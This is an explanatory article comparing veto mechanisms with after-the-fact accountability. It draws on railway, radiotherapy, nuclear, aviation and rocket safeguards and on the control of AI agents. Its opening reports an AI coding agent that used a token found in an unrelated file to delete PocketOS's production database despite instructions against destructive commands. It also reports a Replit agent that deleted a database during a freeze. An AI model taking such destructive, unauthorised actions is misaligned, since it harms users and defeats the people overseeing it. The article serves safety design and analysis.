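# Veto mechanisms for AI systems in safety-critical settings, and how they differ from after-the-fact accountability

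## What is a veto, and how does it differ from holding someone to account afterwards?

A veto is the power to stop a proposed action before it takes effect, but not to choose a different one. The word is Latin for "I forbid", and the tribunes of ancient Rome used the power against other officials. In safety-critical settings, where a failure can kill, injure or do serious damage, the holder may be a person with final authority over a command, or a device or program that checks the command first. After-the-fact accountability begins once an action has had its effect. Somebody finds out what happened, and the people responsible explain themselves and may have to pay compensation, accept a penalty or change how they work.

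The choice between a veto and accountability afterwards now matters in practice for anyone who uses AI agents, which are AI models that carry out tasks by taking actions, such as running commands or sending payments. An agent can take many of these actions in a row with nobody reading them, so somebody has to decide which should wait for a check and which only need to be recorded and answered for later.

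### A deletion in nine seconds

PocketOS makes booking software for car-rental businesses. On 24 April 2026, an AI coding agent (Cursor, running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6) was doing a routine job in the company's staging environment, a test copy of its system. According to founder Jer Crane's *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing* (2026), the agent ran into a credential mismatch and set about fixing it by deleting a storage volume. It found an access token in an unrelated file and wrote a request to Railway, the cloud company that hosted the data. That request was the *proposal*. The volume held the production database, the live database that customers depended on.

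The *veto window* is the time between the proposal and the last moment at which blocking the action still prevents the harm. Here it was close to zero. According to Railway's own account, *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that* (Abdelwahab, 2026), the API, the interface through which programs send the company instructions, ran such a request at once and offered no undo. A person who deleted the same volume from Railway's dashboard would have had 48 hours to change their mind.

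*Execution* took nine seconds and deleted both the data and the backups that PocketOS could see. The *effect* followed over the next day. On Saturday morning, people arrived to collect cars from businesses that had no record of them, because the newest backup Crane could find was three months old.

*Detection* was quick, and Crane was writing publicly to Railway's chief executive within ten minutes. During the *investigation*, the agent answered Crane with a written list of the rules it had broken, and Railway traced the token and the request. The *consequences* included Crane contacting lawyers and advising other customers to reconsider Railway, and Railway extending the 48-hour delay to its API. More than 30 hours after the deletion, Railway still could not tell Crane whether it could recover anything. *'Rogue' AI agent went haywire at tech company* (Leib, 2026) reports that Railway restored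 the data within 30 minutes of its chief executive contacting Crane, and *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database* (Tom's Hardware, 2026) describes the recovery as apparently complete.

On this timeline, a veto can be used only between the proposal and the close of the window, while accountability begins at detection. The gap between the window closing and detection is sometimes far longer than ten minutes. Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues (2026) recount in *Who Can Say No?* that engineers at OpenAI noticed unauthorised traffic from agents under evaluation in May 2026 but understood its wider significance only after an audit in July.

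The step at which someone can still block an action is its *veto point*. Railway had one on its dashboard but not on the path the agent took. The decision made at a veto point must also control whether the action runs. Deng, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Auditable Authorization for LLM Agents*, replayed publicly shared workflows built with the automation tool n8n, each with a step at which a person approves or rejects what comes next. In four of the 59 they could compare, the protected action ran after the person chose Reject, a fault an inspector would miss by checking only that an approval step existed. Three of those workflows never checked the person's answer. The fourth followed its rejection branch, but that branch recorded the status as "Approved".

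### What counts as a veto

Montesquieu made the essential distinction in 1748, in *Of the Laws Which Establish Political Liberty, with Regard to the Constitution*, a part of *The Spirit of the Laws*. The power of resolving is the right to ordain something or to amend what others have ordained, while the power of rejecting is only "the right of annulling a resolution taken by another". He wanted the king to share in lawmaking only through the power of rejecting.

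A device that blocks a dangerous command and issues a safer one therefore both vetoes and, in Montesquieu's sense, resolves. Its designers have to answer for the new command as well as for blocking the original.

Approving a whole system is different from approving a single action. A regulator that licenses a machine, or a company that gives an agent access to its files, decides once about a large class of future actions before any specific one is known. Crane in effect did this when he picked the most expensive model on offer and wrote safety rules for it. *Dial E for Ethical Enforcement* (Sahoo, Jain and colleagues, 2026) applies the word "veto" at this level. It proposes giving researchers and affected communities "institutional veto power", a formal authority to halt the use or transfer of AI research when there is a credible risk of weaponization. This is a veto if the proposed action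 is the transfer, but it gives nobody a say over the system's individual actions afterwards.

Interruption stops an action that has already begun, but does not undo what the action has done so far. Interrupting the deletion of a database, for example, leaves only part of the database. Rosenbacke and colleagues treat prevention and interruption as one when they define control as a capacity to act "while intervention can still alter the outcome". That is sensible for many purposes, but it helps to distinguish the two because half-finished actions can themselves be dangerous.

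Rollback restores an earlier state after an effect has occurred. PocketOS recovered its data this way, but the rollback did not undo the disruption to its customers that Saturday. A system fails Deng and colleagues' test of "refusal safety" if a denied effect occurs at all, even if something later reverses it.

### Five choices in the design of a veto

Someone or something must have the power to veto. Before a rocket launch, as Rosenbacke and colleagues note, a controller asks every station in turn, and a single "no-go" holds the launch without that station having to persuade anyone. *Before the Tool Call* (2026) describes a scheme for authorising agents' actions in which a program has this power. The program compares each command with written rules and returns one of three answers: allow, deny or escalate. No AI model takes part in that evaluation, so the same inputs always produce the same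 answer.

Vetoes also differ in what happens when nobody responds. Under a *consent default*, nothing happens unless someone approves. Under an *exception default*, the action goes ahead unless someone objects. Railway offers both: changes that a user stages on its platform wait until the user presses deploy, whereas a deletion goes through after 48 hours if nobody intervenes. Montesquieu thought that approval by the holder of a veto amounts to a declaration that he will not use it. That is true under an exception default, but under a consent default the action cannot run without approval. Political scientists usually mean this stronger arrangement. George Tsebelis, in *Decision Making in Political Systems* (1995), defines "veto players" as the actors whose agreement is required to change the status quo. A default is also needed for when the checking machinery itself fails. *Before the Tool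 Call* sets it to deny whenever the rules are unavailable or the agent's credentials have expired.

A *hard block* is a check that the person or system facing it cannot override, and a *soft block* is a warning that they can override, usually by clicking or giving a reason. Whether a check is hard or soft depends on who faces it. A box that asks the user to type DELETE may make a person pause, but an agent that can type will fill it in, so Crane asks for confirmations that an agent cannot complete, for instance by text message or email. A written instruction is weaker than either kind of block. The agent at PocketOS had been instructed not to run destructive commands, and Crane calls such prompts "advisory, not enforcing". Fortune (2025) describes an earlier case in which an agent from the software company Replit reportedly deleted a live database belonging to the entrepreneur Jason Lemkin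 during a declared "code and action freeze".

PocketOS's protection failed on coverage, the set of actions that the veto reaches. The delay applied to one way of deleting a volume but not to another. An agent has no particular reason to prefer the protected route, and a token on disk made the unprotected one easy. *Before the Tool Call* therefore requires that no command can run without an "allow", whatever path it takes.

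The fifth choice is how independent the veto is of what it checks. *Faramesh* (2026), another control scheme for agents, places a separate boundary between the agent and the outside world. The agent may propose any action, but only actions the boundary authorises are executed, whichever model or framework proposed them. A rule in the agent's own prompt lacks this independence, because the model that misjudges an action also applies the rule. People can lose their independence too. Rosenbacke and colleagues would test the independence of a supervisor inside an AI company by asking who can fire the supervisor and who pays their pension.

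### What accountability means

People use the word "accountability" much more loosely, and the Dutch scholar of public administration Mark Bovens tried to make it more precise. In *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (2007), he defines it as a relationship between an actor and a forum in which the actor must explain and justify their conduct, the forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences. The forum might be a court, a parliament, an auditor, a professional tribunal or a journalist. The more recent *An Interactionist View of Accountability* keeps the same sequence of explanation, debate and consequences.

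Under this definition, publishing data is transparency but not accountability if no particular forum examines the data. Bovens also requires that the actor could face consequences, though a forum need not always impose them, so an actor who volunteers information with nothing at stake is not accountable. The agent's written "confession" at PocketOS does not meet this requirement, because Crane could question the agent and condemn what it had done, but the agent faced no possible penalty. Railway's published account comes closer, since its customers can leave.

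Bovens calls accountability retrospective in nature and treats it as one form of control among several, but he admits that the boundaries are not sharp. The consequences a forum imposes can include a veto over the actor's later decisions. A parliamentary committee may make a minister justify a position before a negotiation in Brussels, and the minister may have to change it. People also behave differently when they expect to be questioned later. One body can therefore hold both a veto and the power to hold someone to account, but accountability affects future actions only through what the actor anticipates, without directly controlling the actions themselves.

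People often use "accountability" for four narrower ideas. One is *answerability*, the duty to explain. *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* (2026) distinguishes a duty to take precautions beforehand from answerability afterwards, which it applies regardless of fault because the person in charge had an earlier opportunity to take precautions. On that view, Crane owed his customers an explanation even if he had done nothing wrong. Rosenbacke and colleagues add that a record of who decided what provides only answerability, and that it becomes accountability only when the explanation can lead to correction, repair or sanction.

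*Liability* is a legal duty to pay for harm, and the economics of liability studies whether the prospect of paying makes people careful. *Blame* is the judgement that somebody did wrong, and here the parties disagreed about who had. Crane blamed Cursor and Railway, while Railway's chief executive spoke of a "rogue customer AI" with an all-powerful token. Crane wrote that Railway's tokens could not be limited to particular operations or environments. Abdelwahab replied that narrower tokens existed, but that the steps for creating a token did not make the choice obvious. Bovens calls this kind of difficulty "the problem of many hands". *Learning* can go ahead before liability or blame is settled, as it did when Railway changed its API within days.

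### The two compared

| | Veto | After-the-fact accountability |
|---|---|---|
| Timing | Between the proposal and the close of the veto window | From detection onwards, possibly for years |
| Information available | The proposal, and a prediction of what it would do | What actually happened, so far as records survive |
| What it needs in order to work | A veto point on every path to the action, a holder who sees the proposal in time, and a "no" that really stops it | A record, an actor whom the forum can identify, and a forum that can impose consequences |
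| What it does for the victim | Prevents the harm, often without the victim ever knowing | Explains the harm and may compensate for it; may spare the next victim |
| Typical failure | Lets a harmful action through (a missed veto) or stops a harmless one (a false veto) | Finds nobody to answer, or imposes nothing on those it finds |

The difference in information explains much of the rest of the table. A veto holder has to guess what an action will do, and may block a safe one or allow a harmful one, whereas an investigator knows what happened. Montesquieu saw another drawback to vetoes. He opposed letting the legislature halt the executive, whose work is mostly "momentary operations", and he thought the tribunes had done "infinite mischief" by doing so at Rome. He wanted the legislature to examine afterwards how ministers had carried out the laws, and to punish them where necessary. An AI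 agent's work also consists largely of momentary operations, so his objection has some force there too, though less when an operation is irreversible.

The same mechanism can both veto an action and support accountability afterwards. *Auditable Agents* (2026) describes a checkpoint that intercepts an action such as sending an email, tests it against policy, refers it to a person if necessary, and writes a signed record whether the action is allowed or blocked. This record provides evidence needed for a later inquiry. However, such systems record which program carried out the action more reliably than they record the chain of people and agents who delegated it.

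### Two hard cases

Suppose a company names an engineer who may veto any deletion, but never shows her the proposed deletions. Whether she has a veto depends on what happens when she doesn't respond. Under a consent default, deletions need her approval, so she blocks all of them, even the harmless ones, until somebody starts showing her the proposals. This power is real but very crude. Under an exception default, deletions go ahead unless she objects, so she can't stop any of them. Crane was roughly in this second position, since he would have forbidden the deletion but learned of it only after the data was gone. The engineer's title can't protect the database, though it may still matter after an accident because it identifies someone to blame.

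A monitor might read the log of every command one second after the command runs. If the command was a deletion that has already finished and can't be undone, one second is too late to save the data, just as Crane's ten minutes were. *Faramesh* classes logging on its own as an after-the-fact control and makes no exception for logs that are read quickly. Under Railway's new rule, however, an agent's deletion request only starts a 48-hour clock, and the data isn't permanently lost until the end of it. If the same monitor can cancel the request, it has nearly the whole 48 hours to do so. It therefore has a veto over the permanent loss, although it can only roll back any outage that began when the volume went out of service.

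Whether a check counts as a veto therefore depends on which harm it is meant to prevent and whether that harm has already happened by the time anyone can act, not on the length of the delay alone. Some actions leave no time to intervene afterwards. Among the four workflows that ignored a rejection, one sent a reply to a customer and another published a post on social media. Checking the log even a second later is too late if the customer has already read the reply.

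## Which machines already block dangerous actions automatically?

Engineers built automatic vetoes into machines long before AI agents existed, usually where a person would react too late or might not react at all. The oldest kind is the *interlock*, a device that makes a dangerous action physically or logically impossible until stated conditions hold. Many later systems put the machine into a *safe state*, one in which it can be left without harm, as when a train is stopped. Railways, hospitals, nuclear plants, air forces and rocket companies have relied on such devices, and investigators have studied several of the failures in detail.

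### Railways

A train can't steer, so its safety depends on the points matching the signals. Points, which Americans call switches, are the movable rails that send a train onto one track or another. On early railways a signalman worked points and signals with separate levers, and he could clear a signal for a route the points were not set for. In 1856 the English engineer John Saxby patented a frame that linked the levers. In frames of this kind, notched bars slide between the levers and block a signal lever until the points levers are in the right positions. Clearing the signal then locks the points levers. The signal stays at danger unless the signalman clears it, and he has no ordinary way to overrule the frame.

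Interlocking can hold a signal at red, but it does not stop a driver from passing it. At Chatsworth, near Los Angeles, on 12 September 2008, a dispatcher had set a switch to send an oncoming freight train into a siding, so the circuits could show only red to a Metrolink commuter train. The US National Transportation Safety Board's *Collision of Metrolink Train 111 With Union Pacific Train LOF65-12* (2010) reports that the commuter train's engineer (its driver) passed the red signal at 4:21:56 p.m. at 44 miles per hour. The phone network logged a text message from him five seconds later. At 4:22:23 the trains met head-on, each at more than 40 miles per hour, and 25 people died, including the engineer. The freight crew had seen the commuter train only seconds earlier, on leaving a tunnel, and their emergency brakes could not prevent the collision.

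Managers had counselled the engineer twice about his phone use, but he still sent or received 41 text messages on duty that day. The NTSB still recommended stronger accountability through cab cameras, expecting that regular review of the recordings by managers would be a "significant deterrent". It was more definite about Positive Train Control (PTC), which brakes the train when the engineer fails to, concluding that the collision "would not have occurred" if the line had had PTC.

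A positive train control (PTC) computer in the locomotive tracks the train's position and speed, receives limits on where the train may go by radio, and keeps recalculating the distance the train would need to stop. If the train is about to run past a limit, the computer typically warns the engineer first and then applies the brakes. US law requires PTC systems to guard against collisions between trains, derailments from excessive speed, entry into track work zones, and movement through a switch in the wrong position.

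The Federal Railroad Administration's *Positive Train Control Status Report* (2015) traces the idea of positive train control (PTC) to a federal order of 1922, and notes that Germany, Britain and France have had some form of automatic train control since the 1930s. By 2008, PTC had been on the NTSB's list of most wanted safety improvements since the list began in 1990, with little effect. The Rail Safety Improvement Act became law that year, 34 days after the Chatsworth collision. It required PTC on main lines with regular passenger trains and on busy freight lines carrying certain hazardous materials. Congress later moved the deadline from 2015 to the end of 2020. Two days before that deadline, the Federal Railroad Administration (2020) announced that PTC was operating on all 57,536 required route miles.

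The number of lives PTC has saved is harder to establish. The Belfer Center's *The result of 50 years of NTSB investigations and advocacy* reports that, by the NTSB's count up to January 2021, PTC could have prevented 154 accidents, which killed 305 people and injured 6,883. Those figures measure the harm that occurred without the veto over roughly half a century. According to its *Quarterly Reports of Positive Train Control System Performance* (2024), the Federal Railroad Administration measures the benefit since then by having railroads count the PTC interventions that it is "reasonable to assume" prevented an accident. These counts are estimates, because railroads cannot observe what would have happened otherwise.

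The Federal Railroad Administration's *Positive Train Control Systems* (2024) reports that in 2023, faults outside the locomotive kept PTC from starting up on about 236 passenger trains and 894 freight trains. Such a train generally may not depart, so the safe state can strand passengers and delay freight. PTC also does not prevent some collisions. An article in the railway magazine *Trains* quotes the head of the regulator as wanting future versions to prevent rear-end collisions at *restricted speed*, a low speed at which the engineer must be able to stop short of anything in sight.

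### Radiotherapy

The Therac-25, a radiotherapy machine built by Atomic Energy of Canada Limited, could treat a patient with an electron beam or with X-rays, which it made by firing a beam about a hundred times stronger at a metal target. A turntable moved the right equipment into the beam's path for each treatment. The dangerous action to block was firing the strong beam without the target in place.

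The Therac-20, a radiation therapy machine, had independent circuits and mechanical interlocks that stopped the beam from firing when the machine was set up unsafely, whatever the computer did. Its manufacturer, AECL, did not carry all of them over to the later Therac-25, and relied on software to check the set-up before the beam came on. Between June 1985 and January 1987, six patients in the United States and Canada are known to have received massive overdoses, and at least three died of them. *An Investigation of the Therac-25 Accidents* (Nancy Leveson and Clark Turner, 1993) is still the standard account.

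In March 1986 an operator in Tyler, Texas, typed "x" for X-rays when she meant "e" for electrons. She corrected it within the roughly eight seconds that the machine took to set its magnets, but the program did not register the change properly. The screen showed the corrected treatment, but the machine fired the strong beam with no target in the way. It then paused, displaying "Malfunction 54" and a reading that suggested too small a dose. This pause was a soft block, which the operator could override by pressing a single key, P. The machine stopped many times a day over trivial faults, and operators often pressed P to carry on. She did so, and the patient received a second overdose while trying to get off the table. He died five months later. The same error killed another patient at the same hospital after a treatment in April.

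An accident in Yakima, Washington, in January 1987 had a different cause. The program checked the turntable's position only when a stored number was not zero. A set-up routine added one to the number on each pass, but its memory could hold only 256 values, so on every 256th pass the number returned to zero and the program skipped the check. The operator happened to press the "set" button at one of those moments, and the beam came on with the turntable in the wrong position.

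The Therac-20 allows a nearly controlled comparison, because its software had the same editing error as the machine at Tyler. A physicist at the University of Chicago noticed that fuses and breakers on his Therac-20 tended to blow when new students were learning to use it, and traced this to the unusual ways they edited the settings. The students had been triggering the same fault that killed patients in Texas, but the Therac-20's hardware had been blocking its effect.

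AECL had also judged the new machine safe in a 1983 analysis that left out software errors, yet put the chance of the computer selecting the wrong mode at four in a billion. After an overdose in Hamilton, Ontario, in 1985, the company suspected a faulty switch. It could not reproduce the failure, but modified the machine anyway and announced that safety had improved by a factor of at least 100,000. Three more patients then received fatal overdoses. Under pressure from American and Canadian regulators, AECL eventually put back independent hardware safeguards, including a circuit to cut off the beam after one abnormal pulse and a separate sensor for the turntable.

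### Nuclear reactors

A nuclear reactor's protection system shuts down the chain reaction when a measurement, such as the neutron level, coolant pressure or water level in the steam generators, passes a limit. This interrupts a process already under way, but it acts as a veto over the damage that would follow. Each measurement is taken by several separate sensors, or *channels*. In a common arrangement there are four, and the reactor shuts down when any two show a reading past the limit, so a single faulty sensor can neither cause a shutdown nor prevent one.

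In a pressurised water reactor, the most common type, electromagnetic devices hold the control rods above the core. To shut the reactor down, the protection system opens circuit breakers to cut power to these devices, and the rods fall under gravity into the core, where they absorb neutrons. The rods also fall if the power fails. Operators can order a shutdown by hand at any time, but they can't cancel an automatic one. They can switch off particular triggers only in defined conditions, such as certain stages of startup.

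On 25 February 1983, operators were starting up Unit 1 of the Salem plant in New Jersey when low water in a steam generator triggered an automatic shutdown signal. The reactor had two breakers in series, and opening either one would have released the control rods, but neither opened. The operators saw that the reactor was still running and shut it down by hand about 30 seconds after the signal. The reactor was at low power, and the core was not damaged.

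Investigators then found in the plant's records that the automatic shutdown had also failed three days earlier. That time, an operator had pressed the manual control at almost the same moment as the automatic signal arrived, so the reactor shut down as expected and nobody noticed that the automatic system had failed.

The sensors and the logic behind them had worked on both days. A small mechanical attachment on each breaker should have released it when the voltage dropped, but both attachments had stuck after wear and poor maintenance. The manual control succeeded because it also powered a coil on each breaker that forced it open in a different way. Salem had two breakers but only one method of opening them automatically, and the same neglect disabled it in both. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission had plants with this kind of breaker connect the automatic signal to the coil as well. It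 also required operators to review the records of every unplanned shutdown before restarting, and proposed fining Salem's owner $850,000.

### Fighter aircraft

Fighter pilots sometimes fly undamaged aircraft into the ground because they are disoriented or because a hard turn has drained blood from their brains and made them pass out. *Auto GCAS*, a page by F-16 manufacturer Lockheed Martin, attributes 75 percent of F-16 pilot deaths to such crashes. Older systems only gave a warning, which an unconscious pilot cannot respond to.

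The Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) predicts the aircraft's path and compares it with a stored map of the terrain. If a crash is imminent and the pilot does nothing, the system rolls the wings level, pulls up at five times the force of gravity, and returns control to the pilot. An aircraft cannot stop in mid-air, so the system can block a fatal dive only by commanding another manoeuvre. It therefore combines what Montesquieu called the power to reject a decision with the power to resolve, meaning to order an action.

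Shapiro, in *Point of Recovery*, an article for the US Air Force's own magazine, lists three requirements that the system must meet in order of priority:

1. *Do no harm.* It must not make the aircraft lose controlled flight, exceed the limits of aircraft or pilot, or put either in danger.
2. *Do not interfere.* It must stay in the background while the pilot flies low, attacks targets or flies in close formation, and act only when needed to prevent a crash.
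3. *Prevent collisions.*

The system's purpose comes last because pilots can turn the system off. If it kept taking the controls during low flying, pilots would soon stop switching it on, and it would save no one. *Trust-Based Analysis of an Air Force Collision Avoidance System* (Lyons, Ho and colleagues, 2015) found, in interviews with 15 test pilots, that their trust came mainly from the system's ability to avoid false alarms.

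To achieve this, the developers measured how late the system could act. Test pilots flew towards terrain in different conditions and pulled up when they reached their own comfort threshold. They then rated their anxiety, which showed whether they had pulled up earlier or later than intended. Lyons and colleagues describe the resulting *nuisance budget*, the time between the moment when a pilot would no longer consider an automatic recovery a nuisance and the last moment when the hardest possible pull-up would clear the ground. During this final part of the veto window, a block is both acceptable and still in time. The developers measured the budget in seconds, whereas earlier systems had used height above the ground.

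The best-known rescue happened over Arizona in May 2016, and Hobbs, Mote and colleagues (2022), in *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems*, follow it by altitude:

- *Above 17,000 feet.* A student pilot passes out in a turn at nearly nine times the force of gravity, and the turn becomes a dive. In less than ten seconds the F-16 will be below 8,000 feet.
- *12,500 feet.* His instructor, watching from another aircraft, radios "two recover", "two" being the student.
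- *11,000 feet.* A recorded voice in the cockpit has just called out "altitude, altitude". The instructor repeats his order with more urgency.
- *9,000 feet.* The instructor shouts it a third time. At the same time, Auto GCAS takes over and begins to roll the wings level.
- *About 8,000 feet.* The recorded voice changes to "pull up". The aircraft is already recovering, and clears the ground by less than 3,000 feet.

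The instructor saw the danger in time and knew what to do, but he could not control the student's aircraft. According to Shapiro, the student would have died in less than four seconds without the system. At first the instructor could not tell whether the student had woken up or the system had saved him. He found out from the cockpit recording after the mission.

That was the fourth confirmed save. Lockheed Martin now counts 12, involving 13 pilots and 12 aircraft, since the system entered service in late 2014. The Air Force Research Laboratory's *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance* lists 12 pilots and 11 aircraft. Neither page is dated, and the difference may only reflect when each was last updated. Both pilot counts already exceed the ten lives that the Air Force, in 2016, expected the system to save over the F-16's remaining service life. The saves are also more certain than PTC's because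 a recording shows whether the pilot was responding as the aircraft approached the ground.

The Air Force could have had the system much sooner. It worked by the early 1990s, but officials halted the programme because accident data did not seem to justify it. According to Shapiro, Colonel Pete Mapes reviewed the data in 2003 and found that nobody had divided the accidents by hours flown. After doing so, he concluded that the system alone addressed more than three quarters of deaths in fighter aircraft. Other forces are now following. The trade magazine Aviation Week reports that the US Navy will begin fitting it to two more types of aircraft. On 2 December 2026, the Israeli newspaper Maariv's *עסקה בעשרות מיליוני דולרים* reported a contract to equip Israel's F-16s with a system that takes over before a crash, even if the pilot is unconscious.

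### Rocket launches

A rocket that veers off course may carry hundreds of tonnes of propellant towards a town. On American launches, a *range safety officer* traditionally tracked the flight on displays and could destroy the rocket by radio. The officer worked for the launch range, not the team flying the rocket, and so had less reason to hope that a failing flight would recover. When the space shuttle Challenger broke apart in January 1986, its two boosters kept flying, and the range safety officer destroyed them about 37 seconds later.

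Autonomous flight termination moves the decision to destroy a rocket from an officer on the ground to a unit on board. Before launch, engineers load rules, such as boundaries the rocket must not cross. During the flight, the unit works out the rocket's position from its own navigation data and fires explosive charges if the rocket breaks a rule. SpaceX's Falcon 9 first flew with such a system in the primary role in February 2017. The system needs fewer people and less tracking equipment on the ground, and it does not depend on a radio link or human reflexes. However, nobody can make an exception during the flight, so the judgement an officer once exercised in seconds has to go into the rules beforehand. The safe state is a destroyed rocket whose wreckage falls inside an area that officials have cleared of people.

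On 20 April 2023, SpaceX launched its Starship rocket on a first full test from the coast of Texas. Several engines failed, and the rocket lost its steering and began to tumble. By SpaceX's account, the flight safety system responded correctly by issuing the destruct command, and every charge fired as expected. But the charges were not enough to destroy the rocket at once, and it broke up only after a delay that Elon Musk, the company's chief executive, put at about 40 seconds. The rocket was over the sea by then, and the break-up hurt nobody.

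The US Federal Aviation Administration, which licenses launches, closed the investigation that September with 63 corrective actions for SpaceX, including more analysis and testing of the flight safety system. On the second flight, in November 2023, the upper stage broke a flight rule after a fire, and the safety system destroyed the stage.

### Features that recur

The blocks that worked did not rely on the person or program they checked. The fuses on the Therac-20 blew regardless of the state of the software, and Auto GCAS did not need a conscious pilot. Hobbs and colleagues add a practical reason to keep the check separate, which is that engineers can then verify it without analysing the main controller. Verification gets no harder as the controller grows more complex, and engineers don't have to repeat it when the controller changes. For the same reason, engineers now put such checks around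 controllers built from neural networks, which are very hard to verify directly.

Simple checks are easier to trust, but they can cover fewer dangers. A notched bar has very few ways to fail, but it can compare only the positions of levers. PTC and Auto GCAS need maps, sensors and a good deal of computing to predict where a vehicle is going. The Federal Railroad Administration describes PTC as "composed of many subsystems and dependent on external networks", and a failure in any of them can keep a train in the station. AECL had less reason to use a complex check in the Therac-25. A switch can detect whether the turntable is in position, but AECL gave that check to a program that was also running the rest of the machine.

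A safe state may be safe only for a while, or only if the machine gets there in the right way. Reactor fuel keeps producing heat after the chain reaction stops. At Fukushima in 2011, the operating reactors shut down automatically when the earthquake struck, but the tsunami then cut off the power for their cooling, and three cores melted. At Chernobyl in 1986, inserting the control rods to shut down the reactor increased the reaction in the lower part of the core for the first few seconds, because the rods had graphite sections that displaced water. Designers of a veto therefore have to know what happens on the way to the safe state and what the machine will need once it gets there.

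Tests have to include the last physical step. By Shapiro's count, Auto GCAS made 1,670 automatic recoveries over 103 test flights without a failure before it entered service. The systems at Salem and on Starship both detected the danger and issued the correct command, but the final mechanical part did not work as intended. A test that ended at the command would have passed both. Each fault was repaired only after an investigation, and prompting such repairs is one of the more useful things that accountability does for a veto.

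People also sometimes need to switch these systems off, at least for repairs, and accidents happen while they are off. In February 2018 an Amtrak train ran through a misaligned switch at Cayce, South Carolina, and hit a stationary freight train, killing two of the Amtrak crew. According to Trains magazine, PTC would have prevented the collision, and the railway had shut down the signals there to install it.

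American railroads already need the regulator's approval to disable positive train control (PTC) temporarily. Rules the Federal Railroad Administration proposed in October 2024 would also require them to show that an outage is as narrow and as short as possible. If a fault stopped PTC from starting on many trains at once, the trains could run under speed limits for 24 hours and then only at restricted speed, to encourage quick repairs. On the Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine, an operator could press P to resume a paused treatment up to five times before the machine required a full reset.

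## How can an automatic check block an AI controller's unsafe command?

Auto GCAS checks a human pilot, but the same arrangement works when a neural network is in control. A *learned controller* is a program that learns from data how to steer, brake or fly, instead of following rules that an engineer wrote. According to *Synergistic Simplex* (Bansal, Yeghiazaryan and colleagues, 2026), the methods for proving how a neural network will behave do not scale to the large networks in modern self-driving systems. Testing cannot establish that these networks are safe enough either. Hobbs and colleagues explain that commercial aviation sets its threshold for an "extremely improbable" failure at one in a billion flight hours, and a single aircraft would need more than 114,000 years to fly that many hours.

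A safety filter checks each command the controller issues, so the controller itself doesn't need to be verified. Suppose the system starts in a state from which some known command keeps it safe. The filter lets a new command through only if it leads to another such state. Otherwise, the filter issues the known safe command, which also leads to such a state. Either way, a known safe command is still available after the step, so the same reasoning applies to every later step. This safety guarantee doesn't depend on how the controller chose its command, so it holds even if the controller is wrong every time.

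The Robotarium is a laboratory where people run their own code on a swarm of small wheeled robots over the internet. Its operators could not feasibly verify every user's program, so an automatic filter treats each program as a black box and adjusts any command that would make the robots collide.

Hobbs and colleagues do not recommend a filter for every system, because it adds cost and more parts that can fail. A simple controller that engineers can verify exhaustively does not need one. They also want some confidence in the main controller, because if it were always wrong, the filter would keep the system safe but the system would never complete its task.

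### Acceptable now, and avoidable for ever

The *constraint set* contains every state that is acceptable at this moment. The *safe set* contains the states from which the system can still avoid harm forever. In an example from Hobbs and colleagues, a car driving at 100 miles per hour toward a wall two feet away is in the constraint set because it has not hit anything, but it is outside the safe set because no brakes could stop it in two feet.

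A slower car shows where the boundary lies. It is travelling at 20 metres per second (72 km/h) towards a stationary obstacle, and its brakes can slow it by 6 m/s². The distance it needs to stop is its speed squared, divided by twice the deceleration:

$$\frac{v^2}{2a} = \frac{20^2}{2 \times 6} = 33.3 \text{ m}$$

The car can still stop with 34 metres left, but with 33 metres left a collision is certain, although the road in front of the car is still empty. The veto therefore has to keep the car within the safe set, where it can still avoid a collision. If the veto enforced only the constraint set, it would not intervene until the moment of impact.

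The longer the brakes take to apply, the earlier the veto must come. An automatic check that takes 0.1 seconds to apply the brakes lets the car travel another 2 metres, so it must act by 35.3 metres. A person with a reaction time of 1.5 seconds lets it travel another 30 metres and must act by 63.3 metres. The person must therefore act 28 metres, or 1.4 seconds, earlier than the automatic check. The main controller might well have braked without help during those 1.4 seconds, so a human supervisor who always acts in time will sometimes stop a car that was about to stop anyway.

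If $d$ is the distance to the obstacle and $v$ is the speed, the constraint set is $d \ge 0$ and the safe set, ignoring delay, is $d \ge v^2/12$. The safe set is *forward invariant*, meaning that with the right commands, a system that starts inside it stays inside it. The safe set depends on what the machine can do, so better brakes would enlarge it even on the same road.

Engineers can calculate the whole safe set for a car on a straight road with one line of algebra. The calculation can become intractable for a machine with many moving parts, so they use a smaller region that they can prove safe. A filter based on that region still blocks every unsafe command, but it also blocks some harmless ones.

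### The Simplex architecture

The computer scientist Lui Sha, one of Bansal's co-authors, pioneered the simplest way to guard a safe set. His *Simplex architecture* has a main controller that performs well but may be wrong, and a backup controller that does little except keep the system safe. A monitor watches the state of the system, and a switching rule decides which controller's command goes through. At each step:

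1. The main controller proposes a command.
2. The monitor predicts the state that the command would lead to.
3. If that state is in the safe set, the command goes through unchanged.
4. If not, the backup controller's command goes through instead.

Suppose the monitor in the car checks the road every 0.1 seconds, and the brakes take 0.1 seconds to respond. At 38 metres from the obstacle, the main controller proposes holding the car's speed at 20 m/s. The car would be at 36 metres by the next check, still farther away than the 35.3 metres at which the monitor must act, so the command goes through. At 36 metres the main controller proposes the same speed, but the next check would come at 34 metres, which is too late. The monitor blocks the command and the backup controller brakes. The brakes take hold at 34 metres, and the car stops about 70 centimetres from the obstacle.

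The monitor must check whether a predicted state is in the safe set. Engineers can work out the set beforehand and store it as a formula, as with the car. Alternatively, the monitor can simulate the backup controller from the predicted state, which is how Auto GCAS determines when to pull up. If the simulated recovery breaks no constraint and ends in a state known to be safe, such as a standstill, the predicted state is safe. Simulating one manoeuvre is much easier than working out the whole safe set, and it copes better with a changing environment, but small errors grow as the simulation runs further ahead.

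The backup controller does not have to be verified either. Hobbs and colleagues describe designs in which it only proposes recovery plans. The monitor checks each plan and stores the latest one that passes. If the backup controller later fails to find a new plan, the system follows the stored one.

The designer must also decide when to hand control back to the main controller. If the monitor hands it back as soon as the danger passes, the main controller may immediately repeat the same command, making the car lurch between full braking and full speed. Many systems therefore keep the backup controller in charge until a further condition is met, such as a fixed time having passed or a person having looked at the problem.

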